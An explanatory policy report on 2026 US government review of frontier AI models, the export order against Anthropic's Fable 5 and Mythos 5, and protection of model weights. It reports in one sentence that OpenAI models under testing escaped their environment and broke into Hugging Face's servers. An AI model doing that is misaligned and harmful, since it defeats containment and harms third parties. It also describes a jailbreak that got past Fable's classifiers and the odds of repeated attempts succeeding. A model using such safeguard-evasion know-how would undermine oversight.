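OpenAI's tests partly support the government's concern. On a benchmark of exploit writing, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. It also found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and built parts of exploits, though it did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. The case for delay was reasonable but not overwhelming, since no catastrophe had followed the launch of GPT-5.6's predecessor,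 GPT-5.5.

The White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July. The preview had lasted 13 days. That short delay was worthwhile if the tests led to better safeguards, but there is no public account of what the government found. In June, officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

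### The clearinghouse opens

The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. It is based in the Treasury, and its participants include providers of open-source software, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House said it was already receiving reports of flaws and deciding which patches should come first (CyberScoop).

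GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* points out that companies have to trust the clearinghouse enough to report what they find. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive information about threats and models in federal systems could attract attackers, and a central list of unpatched flaws would be especially valuable to them. Companies may also hesitate to report because they fear being sued over what they share.

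A temporary 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects companies from some of those lawsuits. It lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and its latest extension was due to end on 30 September 2026. A senior official said at Gold Eagle's launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. In August the Senate passed a ten-week extension, to 11 December, but the House's version of the same spending bill left it out.

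The White House did not name the companies taking part in Gold Eagle or publish the terms, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over the government's records.

### The framework is finished but not published

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, and outsiders had expected to see it. The official said the government would not "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

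The next day, officials went through the framework with a group of companies that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Those present agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Companies that weren't invited learned about it from the press.

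All that is known of the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings who spoke to Axios. They said a covered model must be closed-source, have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the last two conditions were not clearly defined. The framework leaves out open-weight models. A mixture of officials will carry out the reviews, with no single agency in charge.

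During the review, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees" would have limited access. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework covers misuse or accidents inside the company before release, which the order does not address. In July, OpenAI models under internal testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

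But officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This is sensible because testers would then examine nearly the same model and safeguards that the public will get. By then, however, a company's staff may have used the model for months with no government review. A developer that has already planned its launch will also be less willing to make large changes.

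The request also does not fit easily with the order, under which trusted partners get the model after the government's review and before public release. Either the partners' stage is meant to be short or the framework has changed the sequence, but only people who have read the unpublished framework can tell which.

### The case for secrecy

Officials have given little explanation for keeping the framework private. The White House did not reply when Semafor asked why, though TechRadar reports that the White House has defended keeping some parts of the evaluation confidential.

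There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to score just below the threshold and avoid review. The tests might also reveal which kinds of attack worry the NSA most, and therefore where American systems are weak.

Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is a harder question. Intruders could use a public list to decide where to seek access to a powerful model, and in April an outside group gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor. But several partners have announced their own access, and a spy agency could probably identify many of the others. Developers also need some confidentiality because they are handing over unreleased products that competitors would like to see.

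None of these reasons applies to the basic procedure, including which office receives a model, how long a review takes, how a company can challenge a decision and which law authorizes the process. Officials have also shown the framework to a group of competing companies, so a determined foreign government could probably obtain it. The secrecy therefore mainly affects Congress, smaller companies and the public.

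### Hidden standards

On 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Mark Kelly, wrote to the administration about its handling of Anthropic and OpenAI. In the letter, released by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), they accepted that officials may have been responding to real dangers, but objected that the decisions were unpredictable and made by standards nobody could see. They asked for answers within 30 days to nine questions, including what legal powers the government would use, how a company could present evidence in its defence, and how officials would tell a single jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to release.

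They argued that customers who cannot rely on access to American models will turn to Chinese ones, which is plausible, but their evidence was weak. They cited one Chinese company's share price, which roughly doubled after the June export order, but that shows what investors expected rather than what customers did. They also noted that the company that OpenAI's models had broken into used a Chinese model for its investigation. It did so because American models refused to help, which is a problem with safeguards rather than with secret government rules.

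Secrecy also threatens the framework more directly, because a voluntary scheme works only if companies join. Industry figures told Semafor that firms left out of the briefing might not submit their models because they know too little about the process. Officials should especially want to hear from companies whose next models will be close to the threshold.

Independent safety researchers are also affected. OpenAI and two outside research groups published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in within about six weeks. Protect Democracy argued that researchers working on such failures cannot know whether the government tests for them. The concern is reasonable, because the order's benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking, not whether it will hack someone without being told to.

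Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. His description does not fit the text of the order, which does not forbid developers from refusing a review or launching a model without one. It better fits the release of GPT-5.6, since OpenAI waited for the White House before selling the model to the public.

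### Favoured firms

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secret rules may also help the companies that have read them, and the argument has some force. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the chance to influence the draft and can now plan their launches around the final version. A smaller competitor that reaches the threshold next year will have to learn the rules late. Smaller and open-source developers also told Nolan's sources they worry that customers will prefer models that seem to have the government's approval.

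However, most small companies have no model near the threshold, and being left out of the framework could help a company that is trying to catch up, because it avoids a month of review and restrictions on its own staff. Exclusion mainly hurts developers close to the frontier and businesses that want early access as trusted partners. A bank or security firm that has Heron in October can repair its systems a month before a rival that gets it in December.

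Favouritism would be hard to detect. A would-be partner that officials turn down has no published criteria to cite in challenging the decision. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) also notes that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. A federal judge had concluded in August that one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic was retaliatory. This history is a good reason not to rely on trust alone, though it does not show that anyone has misused the framework.

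On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led their letter. The signatories accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions for national security, but they wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They warned that sharing these only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. They also thought Congress, which was considering its own rules for frontier AI, should know what the administration was already doing.

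### The request for the records

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and sued on 1 September after receiving nothing. It did not ask for the classified tests or threshold. In mid-September it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms that companies accept when they join Gold Eagle, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

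Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages in the 30 records it had found. It had to provide an index, which shows that the "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another record is a draft of the executive order from 24 May, three days after Trump postponed the signing, and it includes a discussion of legal authorities with government lawyers.

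Officials relied on three exemptions in the Act to withhold the framework. One covers classified information, although the official who spoke in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps only a few passages are classified, but the government also maintains that it cannot separate out any part for release. Another exemption protects internal deliberations and legal advice. It usually covers discussion before a decision rather than an adopted policy, and officials have said that the framework was complete and that they had already presented it to companies. A court may still side with the government, since judges tend to defer to it on national security.

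The secrecy also affects American allies. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked in October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI has tested several of these models before or soon after their release, and European supervisors have spent months seeking access for their banks. Officials do not appear to have named any model that has gone through the finished process, so outsiders cannot yet compare how it works in practice with what the order promised.

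## The June 2026 export control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. Developers could refuse a government review under Executive Order 14409, but export control law did not let Anthropic refuse this order. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

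### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched the models on 9 June. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to obtain code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told the government what they had found. The report was hard for Anthropic to dismiss because Amazon is one of its major investors, supplies it with computing power and was a launch partner in Project Glasswing.

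Accounts of what happened next differ. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent its order only when that failed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It may have had very little time to respond, because Reuters' source seems to date the administration's first contact to Friday 12 June, the day the order came.

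The letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Dario Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or to give access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that he cited laws on technology useful to foreign intelligence but did not explain why these restrictions were necessary.

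The official who spoke to Axios also said that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, and that this might take a few weeks. Anthropic could improve its safeguards in response to a jailbreak, but it had no control over how long the government's work would take.

### Why Americans lost access too

American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An online service can usually tell roughly where a user is connecting from, but that is little help when the rule depends on citizenship and immigration status. The people in this table are invented.

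| User | Connects from | Could use Fable 5 without a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen in Ohio | United States | Yes |
| Indian citizen with permanent US residence, in Ohio | United States | Yes |
| Canadian engineer on a work visa, in Ohio | United States | No |
| Canadian engineer in Toronto | Canada | No |
| American citizen on a business trip to Toronto | Canada | Unclear, because the letter also covered exports by destination |

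Anthropic would have seen the same thing for all three people in Ohio. Blocking foreign connections would have stopped the engineer in Toronto but not the one on a work visa.

Business customers were even harder to screen. If the Canadian in Ohio worked for a software company whose forty engineers and automated programs all used Fable through one account, Anthropic would see only that account. It would have to trust the company to keep one engineer away from every tool that calls the model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients about such indirect connections, including systems that automatically switch to the newest model.

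With a few months' notice, Anthropic could probably have asked business customers to screen their staff, as companies that handle controlled technology already do. It could not do that on a Friday evening for a product it described as available to hundreds of millions of people. The total shutdown therefore happened as much because the order took effect immediately as because of its wording.

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers lost only their best tool. Defenders lost more, because Glasswing partners and parts of the NSA could no longer use Mythos 5 to look for flaws. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that barring Anthropic's foreign staff might also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. On 14 June more than 80 security executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government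 in an open letter to lift the restrictions.

### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military or intelligence uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Most controls work through a public list, which an exporter checks for its product and destination to find out whether it needs a licence.

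BIS can also skip the list and privately notify one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports, using what lawyers call an is-informed letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about sales to particular customers in China. The Anthropic letter, by contrast, applied to every foreigner in the world.

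The order applied inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in America, the release is legally an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, showing a controlled design to a French colleague in Texas counts as exporting it to France.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Section 4817(b)(1) of the act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence agency in certain countries,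 including China and Russia, or support such an agency's work.

The second provision fits the risk described in Lutnick's letter, that military intelligence in China, Russia or another country of concern would use the models. But a rule about the intelligence services of particular countries is an odd basis for an order that also bars, for example, a Canadian engineer in Ohio. Mayer Brown called a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

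A rule based on nationality helps less the more likely spies are to hide their nationality. Commerce could defend banning all foreigners on the grounds that a Chinese intelligence officer would easily evade a ban limited to Chinese citizens by signing up under a false name and nationality. But he could also evade the broader ban by using an American's account. The order did keep Fable away from foreign spies while it lasted, but mainly because Anthropic shut the model down.

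Section 4817 is not tied to particular countries, so it is the more natural basis for a worldwide control. Either way, the order was lawful only if the regulations covered the models and a foreigner's use of one counted as an export, and lawyers disputed both points.

### Is a model controlled technology?

The act defines technology as information necessary for the "development, production or use" of a commodity, software or another technology. The regulations use "required" instead of "necessary". A drawing of a missile engine qualifies because someone needs it to build the engine. Mayer Brown observed that the letter did not identify anything for which Fable or Mythos was necessary.

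The obvious candidate is hacking software, some of which the regulations already cover. But it is a stretch to call either model necessary for writing exploits, because people wrote them long before these models existed and other models can write them too. The word "models" has been in the regulations' definition since at least 1996, so it cannot have referred to systems like these.

Rozenshtein distinguished three things the government might be trying to control. The model weights fit the law most easily, because they are the technology itself. A January 2025 rule had covered some model weights, though the Trump administration had said it would not enforce the rule. An order limited to the weights would have been much narrower than Lutnick's. Fable's users never receive the weights, so such an order would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees who worked with them directly.

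The second possible export is the model's answers. If Fable gave a foreign user a working exploit, that answer might be controlled technology, and the user would clearly have received it. This seems a better argument than the letter's, because it concerns the outputs officials feared. But it would not justify banning the whole model, since most answers have nothing to do with hacking. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not mention outputs and that Commerce would be restricting answers nobody had yet received.

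The letter covered access to the running model. According to Mayer Brown, this was the first time Commerce had counted a model as controlled technology in its own right, separately from its source code and weights.

The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exception for widely disseminated software. That argument looks weaker than the others because, although many people used Fable, Anthropic had not given any of them the software. The exception would suit an open-weight model better.

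### Is remote access an export?

In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS explained how the export rules apply to companies that rent out computers or software over the internet. Each opinion is based on the facts of a single request, but Mayer Brown says that the industry has relied on them widely and that all three are still on the BIS website.

The 2009 opinion dealt with companies that provided computing power for customers to store data or run programs. Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that the service was not subject to the regulations, because the provider did not send the user any goods, software or technology. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about users' nationality. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic could not answer nearly the same question about its own users.

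Under the opinion, a provider would still be exporting if it sent a foreign customer controlled software or unpublished technical data. BIS also pointed to a separate rule that requires Americans to get a licence for a service, even one outside the export rules, if they know it will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. The law could therefore already apply to some services, but only when the provider knew of a particular dangerous use.

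In 2011 BIS decided that a cloud company was not making a deemed export if its foreign employees saw controlled material that customers had stored on its servers, because the company was not the exporter of that material. Export Law Blog quotes the relevant passage of the opinion. The deemed export rule still covered other controlled technology, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What happens in the cloud stays in the cloud*. Mythos's weights belong to Anthropic, not a customer, so this opinion would not have protected Anthropic if the weights were controlled and its foreign engineers handled them.

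The 2014 case is the closest to Fable's. Customers sent data to an application on the seller's servers and got results back, without downloading the application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that "there is no export of software" in this arrangement. By that reasoning, someone who sends Fable a question and gets an answer has not received Fable itself.

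But the same opinion also said that "there may be export of technology" in such a case. Commerce could therefore argue that sending controlled technical information to a user is an export, even if the software stays on the server. This supports the argument about dangerous answers much more than the argument about access in general.

A 2016 BIS rule makes the broader argument harder to defend. The Harvard essay explains that under this rule technology is released only when it is actually revealed, not when access is theoretical or potential. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the model's design. Commerce might reply that a determined user can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. But under the regulations, giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source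 code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more.

Congress has also acted as though the law did not cover remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 act to let BIS regulate remote access to items it controls. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told the House that existing "physical export controls" let China "access our tech through the cloud" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). A House committee approved the bill 51–0 in April 2025 (Open States legislative records), and the House passed it in January 2026. Senator David McCormick introduced a Senate version in December 2025, which went to the Banking Committee (WTFVote, *Remote Access Security Act*). Neither version had become law by mid-November.

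This is useful but not conclusive evidence against Commerce. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and a court would interpret the 2018 act rather than a bill that one chamber passed eight years later. Even if Lawler's bill had become law, Commerce would still have to show that a model is an item subject to the regulations, because the bill covers remote access to such items.

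Sanctions law was another possible legal basis for the order. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers. The Harvard essay found no single law that clearly supported the order.

Rozenshtein had called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter made the government's position look weaker, because the ban covered all foreigners but the legal ground for it applied only to certain countries. Commerce had a reasonable case for applying the ban to foreign staff who handled the weights, an arguable one for answers that contained exploits, and a weak one for ordinary foreign users.

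### How dangerous was the finding?

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied on 12 June that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The disagreement was about Fable's safeguards, since nobody disputed that the underlying model could be dangerous. Mayer Brown thought the fear of foreign military intelligence had some basis in public information about the models' abilities.

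Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that the company had tried to reproduce Amazon's results with eight weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all eight could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Chinese military intelligence could therefore have used a Chinese model to get the particular help that Amazon had obtained from Fable.

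That is strong evidence about the examples in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique. Researchers who find a way around a safeguard may stop after a few easy demonstrations, and a method that gets an easy request past the classifiers might also work for a hard one. Officials who saw the report three days after launch had reason to want that possibility checked.

Anthropic's classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and also many that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this second group a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable than for any earlier model. The company responded that Amazon's technique had bypassed the block on some requests in the margin, but not the block on clearly dangerous ones.

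Almost all the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which had strong commercial reasons to minimise the problem. The government has published none, though it may have evidence it cannot release. Press accounts that Mayer Brown summarised described a much more serious problem than Anthropic did, in which the technique unlocked the model's full ability to find zero-days and write exploits. Anthropic's version is more credible for now because Anthropic named the models it used and Amazon could contradict it. Amazon instead joined Anthropic in drafting a common standard for judging jailbreaks.

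Even if Anthropic's account is right, a short pause to test the technique would have been defensible, because Fable had many users and an exploit that an attacker obtains stays useful after the developer fixes the safeguard. This argument does not apply to Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the model with its cyber safeguards lifted. A weakness in Fable's safeguards made them no more dangerous than they had been on 9 June.

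There is no direct evidence that the government issued the order out of hostility to Anthropic, though hostility may have made officials quicker to act. Some people suspected that the order was a punishment. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and Commerce negotiated with Anthropic almost daily and then withdrew the order.

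### Mythos returns first

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also attended. Talks continued for the rest of the month. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. He said he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

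*Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the exemption covered a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the ban on Fable 5 in place, so the more dangerous version, Mythos 5, came back first. That order makes sense if officials cared most about who was using a model, because they could examine a list of organisations but not the general public.

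Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. He reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" and said that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. No law requires a company to get such approval before releasing a model. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, but it was still coordinating with the government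 on when they would get it.

### The new classifier and Anthropic's commitments

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour that Amazon had reported. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the reported technique, not other jailbreaks or versions of the technique altered to evade the classifier.

An attacker can also improve the odds by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But that many blocked requests would also give Anthropic a good chance of noticing and closing the account. Anthropic adds that the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

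The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and sends them to Opus 4.8. The settlement therefore made the product somewhat worse for programmers. Anthropic said it would try to reduce these errors over the following weeks.

CAISI tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". That supports the decision to lift the order, but it also weakens the case for imposing it, since the old safeguards got the same description. However, this is Anthropic's summary of a government test, and the phrase doesn't show how many attacks the testers tried or how many worked.

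Anthropic announced four commitments along with Fable's return:

- It will give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign its own staff to help.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the repairs and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws.
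- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for it.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

These were conditions only in a loose sense. Some described work Anthropic was already doing, and once Commerce had withdrawn the controls, it had no licence to attach terms to. Fox Business reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic still had a strong reason to keep its promises, since Commerce could send another letter.

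The dispute also led to a proposal for measuring how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. A shared scale would have given the two sides more precise terms in June than "cyber weapon" and "minor". It would not have ended the argument, because someone would still have to assign the scores, and a developer will tend to be lenient about its own product's faults.

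### Questions in Congress

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would take to lift the order. They wanted answers by 26 June.

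The members asked whether Commerce had followed the process in Section 4817, which provides for consultation between agencies and public notice when the government identifies an emerging technology to control. If it had not, they asked what allowed it to skip those steps.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. That explains how the bureau normally uses such letters, but not why a control based on section 4817 could go ahead without the process in that section.

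Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When lawmakers asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. If CAISI did examine the jailbreak before 12 June, its findings would be the best evidence for the order. They would be especially interesting to compare with the favourable view of the original safeguards that Anthropic later attributed to CAISI.

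Criticism came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

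BIS can send a letter within hours, whereas a public rule takes months and reveals the government's concerns to adversaries. Speed justifies starting with a letter, but not relying on letters permanently. Kessler expected more rules on releasing frontier models and pointed to the voluntary review in the June executive order as the current framework. He also told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it.

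### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes litigation software, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*). Legion had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it.

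Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials. The case would have tested whether using a model remotely is an export.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Neither the government nor the next company to receive such a letter will have a ruling to rely on. Another brief order may also escape review, because a customer loses most of its reason to sue once access returns.

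### The November rule on chips

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a public rule on remote access, but it covered chips. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese companies had been renting time on such chips in other countries' data centres. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

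The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already doing this have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned customers. It took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment for 60 days.

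The rule fits the traditional view of export law better than Lutnick's letter did. BIS controlled the shipment of a physical chip and made the licence depend on who would use the chip remotely, so it did not have to claim that renting a computer is an export. That method would not work for Fable, because Anthropic can serve a user in Toronto or Beijing from a computer in the United States without shipping anything.

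Mayer Brown suggested in June that BIS could publish a temporary control on AI models, with technical thresholds that every developer could read. The November rule included no such control, and it formally removed the unenforced control on model weights. If another model alarms officials as Fable did, Commerce will probably have to send another private letter and rely on the same untested law.

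## Rules for protecting model weights from theft

In November, the Commerce Department formally dropped its unenforced control on model weights, the only US export rule written specifically for them. No federal law sets a standard for how well AI developers in general must guard their weights. Laws in the European Union and California cover the subject but leave developers a lot of room to choose their own level of protection. The safety of the weights therefore depends mainly on the security measures developers have chosen to build. By most estimates, the leading companies can keep out criminals but not a determined government.

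### Why a theft cannot be undone

A developer can cancel a stolen login, but it cannot recall stolen weights or enforce its safeguards on them, and the thief can pass copies to anyone. For example, the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June would have had no effect on a stolen copy.

Stealing a model is also cheap compared with building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited an estimate of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, whereas running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Those figures are old, but the gap between them is why weights are such an attractive target. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, but could perhaps work that out from the weights.

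A government with a stolen copy of Mythos 5 could search for zero-day vulnerabilities in private for as long as it liked. Anthropic would have no record of the requests, so it could not warn the makers of the software under attack.

### How developers can guard the weights

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including software flaws, bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. Good protection against one of these does little against another, so a developer needs several kinds of defence.

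The cheapest safeguard is to give fewer people access to the weights. Most employees who work with a model need only its answers, so a developer can give them an interface that returns answers without letting them copy the weights. Some experts whom RAND interviewed thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

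A developer can also keep the weights on isolated hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, proposes "weight enclaves". These are separate networks, each inside a single building, that run only code the developer has tested and signed. Other research would take place outside the enclaves.

Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and in transit, but encryption is harder to apply to a running model because the chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected area, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips,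 for example, the protection depends partly on the machine's main processor, and commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks.

None of this stops an employee who has legitimate access and decides to help a foreign government. Developers can interview applicants and their referees, monitor sensitive work and require two people to approve anything risky. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough by itself, and suggest that it may need government help.

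### A terabyte through a narrow link

Model weights are large files, so a developer can slow their theft by installing hardware that caps how fast data leaves the machines holding them. Even an undetected intruder would then need a long time to copy the weights.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours over a link that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 93 days at one megabit (a million bits) per second.

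The cap also applies to the model's answers. A reader receiving 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, uses about 1,600 bits per second.

| Outgoing limit | Time to copy the model | Time if the thief first halves the file | Readers served at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 625,000 |
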